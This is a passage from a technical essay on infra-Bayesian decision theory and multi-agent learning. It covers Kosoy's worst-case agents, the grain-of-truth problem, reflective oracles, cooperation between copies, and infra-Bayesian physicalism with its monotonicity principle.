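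### Caution about beliefs and caution about money

The agent is cautious only where it lacks probabilities, so "risk aversion" doesn't quite describe the rule. Suppose an agent suspects that whoever sets the next bit slightly favours 1. A cautious person with the same suspicion might place a small bet on 1, but the agent never will if its belief leaves the bit completely open.

Kosoy replied that an agent with a credal set, if it values money linearly, should bet either as much as it can or nothing, but that more general infra-Bayesian beliefs allow for small bets. In her example, an agent has $0.50 and can bet any part of it on a 1 at even odds. Its belief has two corners. One is certain of a 0 and has a scaling factor of 3, and the other is certain of a 1 and has a scaling factor of 1. If the agent bets x dollars, the corners give these scores:

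if the bit is 0: 3 · (0.5 − x)

if the bit is 1: 0.5 + x

The lower of the two is highest when they are equal, at x = 0.25, so the agent bets half its money. Kosoy was answering a reader who had asked what fact about the world could make 3 the right scaling factor. She said that using a credal set means claiming that the true distribution is one of its members, whereas a more general belief guarantees an amount that varies with the true distribution. Her answer explains what the belief means, but not how an agent should arrive at the number 3.

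Her main defence of worst-case choice is that it produces guarantees. She also mentions an unpublished theorem that, under mild assumptions, almost any guarantee one might want from an agent can be written as an infra-Bayesian hypothesis. If that is right, choosing the worst-case rule doesn't commit an engineer to any particular degree of pessimism, because the hypotheses determine how pessimistic the agent is.

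### Carelessness after good luck

The worst-case rule can also make an agent too careless. For example, an agent can touch a hot stove in unexpectedly good weather and still satisfy its regret bound. In the comments on *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, Kosoy discusses a simpler agent that loses 1 when it observes q and nothing when it observes p. Action b adds 0.1 to the loss, and action a adds nothing. The agent knows nothing about what determines its observations.

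The agent's worst case is to observe q every time. Always taking a is optimal in that case, but so is taking a after q and b after p, because p never occurs. The second policy loses 0.1 whenever the agent does observe p.

Kosoy considered requiring that a policy remain optimal when a little random noise is added to the world. The agent would then sometimes observe p even in the worst case, and wasting 0.1 would count against it. She withdrew the proposal because several hypotheses can be true at once. If a more specific hypothesis, that taking b makes p more likely, is also true, the wasteful policy may be best under that hypothesis. In general, no policy is optimal under both hypotheses.

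She tentatively concludes that the agent may have to touch the stove now and then, because a rich enough prior always includes some way that touching it could help. She adds that early chemists probably looked foolish too. The post's author replies that exploring an unfamiliar stove is reasonable, but that an agent that already knows a stove is hot should still be guaranteed to avoid it after the weather changes. That objection seems right, and nobody has yet found a condition that meets it.

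### The broader case against the theory

The same author spent more than three months studying infra-Bayesianism with Kosoy as a mentor and came away mostly critical in 2023. He thought the theory handled Newcomb-like problems well but had many definitions and very few results that didn't also hold for ordinary Bayesian agents. In his view, it also had no account of traps and didn't explain how a prior could be broad enough for the real world and still allow fast learning. He advised newcomers to try to invent their own theory first.

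Kosoy and her co-authors have since proved regret bounds, which partly address the complaint about results. The problem of traps remains. Kosoy thinks it is natural to assume that a rich and tractable prior exists, because deep learning shows that simple algorithms can do well in many domains.

His most serious objection was to an extension of the theory called infra-Bayesian physicalism, in which an agent's utility depends on which computations the universe runs. The mathematics doesn't allow any computation to have a negative value, so the agent would agree to create a world full of torment in exchange for an ice cream. Kosoy accepts that this is a serious problem. Her best answer so far is that the universe is probably finite, so a world of torment would take up room that the agent could use for something better.

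He also doubted that real agents will come close enough to any ideal model for the difference between Bayesian and infra-Bayesian choice to matter. He observed that Napoleon had goals and revised his beliefs, but that a better theory of Knightian uncertainty would hardly have helped the British generals predict his movements. Aryal and colleagues can't yet answer this doubt, because their agent works only in problems where the state doesn't change and with a few handwritten hypotheses. They leave open how to extend it to large sets of hypotheses and to the function approximators, such as neural networks, that modern reinforcement learners rely on.

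## Copies and other learners in the same world

Another learner adapts to the agent while the agent adapts to it, and it may even run the same program as the agent. A predictor also responds to the agent's policy, but it has no goals and does not learn. FDT prescribes cooperation between exact copies, but researchers in learning theory have found it hard to show even that two learners will come to predict each other.

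### Two players who try to predict each other

Suppose Alice and Bob repeatedly play matching pennies. In each round both choose heads or tails, and Alice wins if the choices match, while Bob wins if they differ. Each is a Bayesian with a list of strategies the other might be using, and each plays the best response given their beliefs about which one it is. Suppose both lists consist of every program that picks its move in under a second. Alice has to run all of these programs to weigh them, which takes her far longer than a second, so her strategy isn't on Bob's list. For the same reason, his isn't on hers. The theorem that Bayesian predictions converge therefore doesn't apply to them.

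*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why longer lists don't solve this. If Bob adds Alice's strategy to his list, his beliefs change, and his best response may change too. Alice then has to add his new strategy, which may change hers, and so on. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a rich class of strategies that also contains the best responses of players who expect their opponents to come from that class. Such a class would be useful because, as Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993, Bayesian players in a repeated game end up close to a Nash equilibrium if each gives some positive probability, a grain of truth, to what the others actually do.

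Small classes are easy to find. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes one for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player cooperates until a round it has chosen, or until someone defects, and then defects forever. If Alice believes that Bob plays this way, her best response has the same form. With the usual payoffs, a patient Alice puts off defecting as long as she sees more than a 0.1% chance that Bob will cooperate in both this round and the next, because waiting costs her $1,000 and may bring her another $1,000,000. But this class leaves out almost everything a real opponent might do, including tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move.

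### Reflective oracles

A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. A player gives it a program, an input and a fraction p, and asks whether the program outputs heads on that input with probability above p. The oracle says yes if the probability is higher than p and no if it is lower. If it is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

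The random answers prevent contradictions. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether its probability of outputting heads is above 50%, then outputs tails if the answer is yes and heads if the answer is no. Any fixed answer would be wrong. But if the oracle says yes half the time, the program outputs heads with probability exactly 50%, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

Wyeth and colleagues consider the class of all strategies that a program with access to such an oracle can compute. They prove that it contains every computable strategy, a mixture that gives some weight to every strategy in the class, and a best response to that mixture. Alice and Bob can therefore each expect the other to use a strategy from the class, and respond optimally with a strategy that is also in the class. If they know the rules of their repeated game and see each other's moves, they eventually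 play almost as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium, where neither could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy alone.

When players don't know the rules, a Bayesian who believes that experimenting is dangerous may never find out what works. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), an earlier version of this work, avoids this problem by using Thompson sampling, which makes the players experiment. Wyeth and colleagues show that strategies of this kind become approximate best responses to one another in any computable game. These strategies are also limit-computable: a program can produce better and better approximations to them but cannot compute how good its current approximation is.

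Wyeth and colleagues call this a general solution to the full problem. Kosoy and Pathak, writing a year later, say that the problem remains open and that reflective oracles are only "some recent progress". They want a class that is natural as well as general. Their reservation seems fair, because all the players have to share one oracle, which determines in advance which set of mutually consistent beliefs they hold. Two learners designed separately would have no such oracle in common. Even a complete solution would lead only to some Nash equilibrium, which in the repeated prisoner's dilemma could be defecting forever.

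### What infra-Bayesian learners can count on

An infra-Bayesian learner can avoid the grain-of-truth problem by leaving the other player's strategy unspecified. Its hypothesis then describes only the rules of the game, and the learner is guaranteed its maximin payoff, the most it can secure whatever the other player does. In matching pennies, it wins half the rounds by tossing a coin whose result the opponent can't predict, which is as many as it would win in the game's Nash equilibrium.

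In the prisoner's dilemma, the guarantee is worth much less. A cooperator may get nothing, while a defector always gets at least $1,000, so the maximin payoff is $1,000 a round. By the folk theorem, if both players are patient enough, almost any pair of average payoffs that the game can produce and that gives each player more than its maximin payoff is the result of some Nash equilibrium. The table gives some examples. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no other outcome would give one player more without giving the other less.

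| Pattern of play | Alice's average | Bob's average | Pareto efficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| both always defect | $1,000 | $1,000 | no |
| they take turns defecting | $500,500 | $500,500 | no |
| Alice always cooperates, Bob does so one round in 100 | $10,000 | $1,000,990 | yes |
| both always cooperate | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | yes |

These patterns are stable because each player threatens to defect forever if the other departs from the pattern. Even in the third pattern, Alice would gain only $1,000 by defecting once, and would then lose an average of $9,000 a round.

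A learner that knows only the rules has no regret in any of these four cases. Kosoy points out that infra-Bayesian learners therefore reach Nash payoffs in two-player games almost automatically, which she finds disappointing. They do so without learning anything about each other, and only their payoffs, not their strategies, have to match an equilibrium.

Tit-for-tat doesn't solve the repeated dilemma either, although people often say it does. When the players are patient, two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium, but so are two players who always defect. If both know which round is the last, they defect throughout in every equilibrium. Two tit-for-tat players are then still close to equilibrium, because the best reply to tit-for-tat over 100 rounds is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which earns $1,000 more than tit-for-tat would, or an average of $10 a round.

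### Infra-Bayesian haggling

Kosoy has proposed a way for infra-Bayesian learners to do better, which she calls infra-Bayesian haggling. The learners work by trial and error until they find an arrangement that lasts. A toy version for the repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how this could produce cooperation. Suppose each learner has three hypotheses and acts on the most promising one that it hasn't rejected:

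1. The other player will cooperate whatever I do. (Defecting then brings $1,001,000 a round.)
2. The other player will cooperate as long as I do. (Cooperating brings $1,000,000 a round.)
3. The other player may do anything. (Defecting brings at least $1,000 a round.)

In the first round both learners defect, so both reject the first hypothesis. In the second round both cooperate. From then on nothing contradicts the second hypothesis, and they cooperate forever.

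This works because they give up the first hypothesis at the same moment. If Alice needs to see two defections before she rejects it, she is still defecting when Bob starts to cooperate. Bob then rejects the second hypothesis and goes back to defecting. Alice soon follows, and both are stuck with $1,000 a round. They can escape if they sometimes reconsider. Suppose a learner that has fallen back on the third hypothesis has a 1% probability each round of starting again from the first. Most attempts fail and cost the learner $1,000. But about once in 10,000 rounds, their attempts are timed so that both start to cooperate in the same round, and after that they cooperate for good.

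Kosoy claims that haggling leads infra-Bayesian learners to Pareto-efficient outcomes. If so, the learners would avoid the first two patterns in the table. They could still end up in the third, where Bob gets a hundred times as much as Alice, because an efficient outcome need not be equal.

Her claim holds only in a limit. It needs assumptions about the prior, and also assumptions about the learning algorithm that she considers plausible but doesn't yet fully understand. She hasn't written out a full proof, which she expects to be fairly easy for deterministic hypotheses and much harder for random ones. She also says that the learners still don't seem to form a theory of each other's minds. In the toy version, Alice learns only which of her hopes Bob fails to meet, without ever considering why he defects.

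### Would copies cooperate because they are copies?

Haggling learners would cooperate because other arrangements had failed. FDT gives copies a different reason to cooperate, even if they meet only once. They compute the same function, so if one cooperates, the other does too. Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning superrationality.

In a 2019 comment on Finnveden's post, Kosoy wrote that superrationality was the only class of problems she was "genuinely unsure how to deal with". She saw little evidence that MIRI's approach had succeeded there. She thought researchers should first show that learners converge to ordinary Nash equilibria, and only then consider agents that read each other's source code.

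Abram Demski was more hopeful that learning could explain superrational cooperation. He mentioned a strategy, similar to Pavlov, that learns the best response when there are no other agents in the environment and reaches Pareto-efficient outcomes with others who use it. In the prisoner's dilemma, a Pavlov player repeats its last move if it did well and switches if it did badly. Suppose two Pavlov players are cooperating and one defects by mistake. The victim gets nothing and switches to defecting, while the other gets $1,001,000 and defects again. Both then get only $1,000, so they switch back to cooperating two rounds after the mistake.

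Demski acknowledged that the strategy converges slowly and doesn't resist exploitation very well. Against a player who always defects, a Pavlov player alternates between defecting and cooperating, so it averages $500 a round, half of what an infra-Bayesian learner is guaranteed. Demski's strategy also requires payoffs without randomness and a definite history of past games. He didn't see how to adapt it to agents that use logical induction, because they generalise from similar problems anywhere in mathematics, including problems they have never met in practice. For agents that don't learn, he pointed to cooperative oracles, which are related to reflective oracles, but he didn't regard them as a real solution.

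Demski and Kosoy also disagreed about what to aim for. Demski thought it reasonable to ask for an algorithm that reaches Pareto-efficient outcomes with other agents that use it. Kosoy thought a Nash equilibrium was more reasonable to expect in general. She asked how similar two algorithms would have to be, and how much worse an agent would do in other situations as a result of being able to cooperate. Later she moved towards Demski's view. She was fairly confident that, among patient players who respond only to each other's last move, mutual cooperation is the only outcome that is stable in a sense she borrowed from thermodynamics. She conjectured that something similar holds for a much wider range of games and strategies.

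Being copies can help learners cooperate even without superrational reasoning. Two deterministic copies in a symmetrical game are in the same position as the robot that plays against its own simulation. No round contradicts the hypothesis "the other player's move matches mine", so an infra-Bayesian learner cooperates. But if the copies draw their own random numbers, their moves sometimes differ and the hypothesis fails. Copies with different experiences can also make different moves. So identical code alone doesn't give a learner the evidence that FDT assumes it has.

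### Agents that predict themselves

Meulemans and colleagues show how learners could cooperate without being exact copies. Their Bayesian learner has hypotheses about whole universes that contain the agent, so unlike an ordinary Bayesian learner, it predicts its own actions along with its observations. Its decisions are then evidence about what similar agents will decide.

For example, suppose such an agent faces a single prisoner's dilemma. It gives a probability s to the other player running the same program and making the same move, and it thinks that otherwise the other player's move has nothing to do with its own. Its expected payoff from cooperating is then higher than its expected payoff from defecting by

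s × $1,000,000 − $1,000

so it cooperates if s is above 0.1%.

The starting value of s can come from a prior that gives more probability to universes with shorter descriptions. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent with such a prior will always treat its own policy as informative about its environment, because a universe that contains similar agents is shorter to describe. If a program is 10,000 bits long, adding a particular unrelated program of that length to the description takes another 10,000 bits, while adding "and another copy of the first" might take only ten. Each extra bit halves the prior probability, so the copy would start with a probability of about one in a thousand and the unrelated program with about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. The agent can then revise these probabilities as it watches the other player.

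Two new kinds of equilibrium describe how these agents behave:

- In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions are correlated with those of others.
- In an embedded equilibrium, the agents also take their true similarities into account.

If each agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth, the agents converge to an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium. They approach an embedded equilibrium only under further conditions. Meulemans and colleagues also prove that there is a universal predictor that can reason consistently about universes containing agents that use it. This predictor gives their agents a grain of truth without the usual kind of reflective oracle.

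The theory offers a learning-based reason for copies to cooperate in a single round, which no Nash equilibrium allows. But its agents reason as evidential decision theory recommends, so they would presumably also pay in XOR blackmail. The theory also judges each agent's actions by that agent's subjective beliefs. Two copies that are both convinced the other would exploit a cooperator could therefore defect forever without testing that belief, and both would count as acting correctly.

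### Beliefs about physics and about programs

Kosoy and Appel's theory of infra-Bayesian physicalism also places the agent inside the world, and it comes closest to FDT's picture. Kosoy explained it to Filan in the podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*.

An ordinary learner's hypotheses have to predict what its sensors will show. A hypothesis about physics therefore has to include both the laws and a description of how fields and particles translate into pixels, which is extremely complicated. This can mislead an agent that prefers simple hypotheses. If someone throws a towel over its camera, the agent may take seriously the absurd hypothesis that the laws of physics change whenever every pixel goes black, because that rule is simple to state in terms of pixels.

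A physicalist hypothesis is a joint belief about the state of the universe and the outputs of all programs. Like a DDT agent's belief, it takes the form of a supracontribution. The state of the universe and the program outputs have to be linked. For instance, if a computer is running some program, the number that will appear on its screen must match that program's output, even if the agent is uncertain about both.

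To find out what would be true if a program returned 0, the agent keeps only the measures in its belief that give no probability to any other output. This is the theory's version of a logical counterfactual. The agent doesn't have to reason from a contradiction, because its belief leaves the output open. If it had already ruled out 0, it would have no useful measures left.

Kosoy and Appel use these counterfactuals to define what it means for the universe to run a program. Suppose a program returns 0 or 1, and a lamp is on exactly when it returns 1. The universe looks different in the two counterfactuals, so it is running the program. If the lamp is always on and nothing else depends on the output, the agent has no reason to think the program is running. If the lamp matches the output only 90% of the time, its distributions in the two counterfactuals overlap by 20%, which suggests the universe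 runs the program with 80% probability. Kosoy and Appel call the general calculation the bridge transform.

The agent locates itself in the world the same way. It knows its own source code and checks whether the universe would differ if this code gave a different output on some input. If the universe would differ depending on which hand the agent raises on seeing a red room, the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room.

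For each policy, the agent supposes that its program's outputs fit that policy and works out the worst-case expected loss. It then picks the policy with the lowest such loss. If two machines in separate rooms run the agent's program on the same description of the prisoner's dilemma, supposing that the program returns "cooperate" means supposing that both machines cooperate. The agent therefore cooperates, for the reason FDT gives. It can do so without having played before, as long as its belief already links both machines to its program.

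This also partly answers which systems compute an agent's decision function, a question FDT leaves open. A system counts if it would be different were the function's output different, and this includes a predictor's simulation. But which systems count depends on the links in the agent's belief. Kosoy proposes starting from a prior that favours simple hypotheses and using experience to shift belief towards the right links. If the other machine runs a slightly different program, that program's output is a separate mathematical fact, and the agent still has to learn how closely the two outputs are related.

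In the theory, the number of copies of the agent doesn't matter. Kosoy argues that there is no clear way to count them, since a single computer might calculate every byte twice to guard against errors. The agent takes responsibility for a run of its program only if the universe also runs the program at every earlier stage of the same history. Without this rule, the agent would have to allow for simulations that start with false memories, and could never trust its memory enough to learn from it.

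Kosoy told Filan that she didn't yet have a good solution for cases where several agents know each other's source code, and that she doubted finding one would require physicalism. She expected physicalism to matter more for agents that can't interact at all. For example, agents in separate universes might do each other favours because each can work out that the other would do the same.

### Why the agent can't wish a program away

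A physicalist agent's loss depends on which programs the universe runs and what they return. Kosoy and Appel have to place a strange restriction on this loss, which they call the monotonicity principle. An agent may prefer that a program runs, but never that it doesn't. For example, it can value the existence of a happy person but can't count the existence of a miserable one as bad. The earlier objection about the ice cream comes from this restriction.

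The restriction follows from how the agent forms its beliefs. Any description of the universe might be a rough summary of a more detailed one. For example, there could be a finer level of reality beneath the quantum fields that runs further programs. The agent can therefore be certain that a particular program is running, but never that it isn't. An agent that judges policies by their worst case would then assume that any program it dislikes is running no matter what the agent does, so its dislike could never affect a choice. Kosoy told Filan that the principle was the weirdest and most controversial part of the theory, and that she didn't have a really good understanding of it.

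### Learning mathematics before acting

At the time of the interview, Kosoy and Appel hadn't proved any bounds on how much a physicalist agent loses while learning. Kosoy has since proposed a definition of learning for such agents. The definition concerns learning about mathematics more than physics, because a physical experiment can destroy the agent, while a calculation can't if one ignores the side effects of running it.

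The proposed agent has three parts. A learner runs calculations on a simulator, which amount to thought experiments, for a computing time τ. It then writes a program for a controller, and the controller deals with the outside world. A good learner should satisfy

Σ_τ loss(τ) ≤ Σ_τ [lowest loss of any policy at τ + ε · P(the agent exists)]

where τ runs over all computing times below N, and ε shrinks to zero as N grows. With enough computing time, the agent should therefore do nearly as well as it could if it already knew the relevant mathematics. It would still depend on its prior about the physical world, which these thought experiments don't test.

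Under this definition, an agent facing the version of counterfactual mugging that uses a digit of π learns the digit and stops paying if Omega keeps using the same digit as the agent's computing time grows. If Omega uses a new digit each time, the agent pays. Kosoy thinks this may resolve the question of how much mathematics an agent should ignore when it decides. She also suspects that such an agent would converge to FDT's choices against a predictor who reads its probabilities, as long as small changes in those probabilities change the predictor's behavior only slightly. She leaves the exact conditions for further research.
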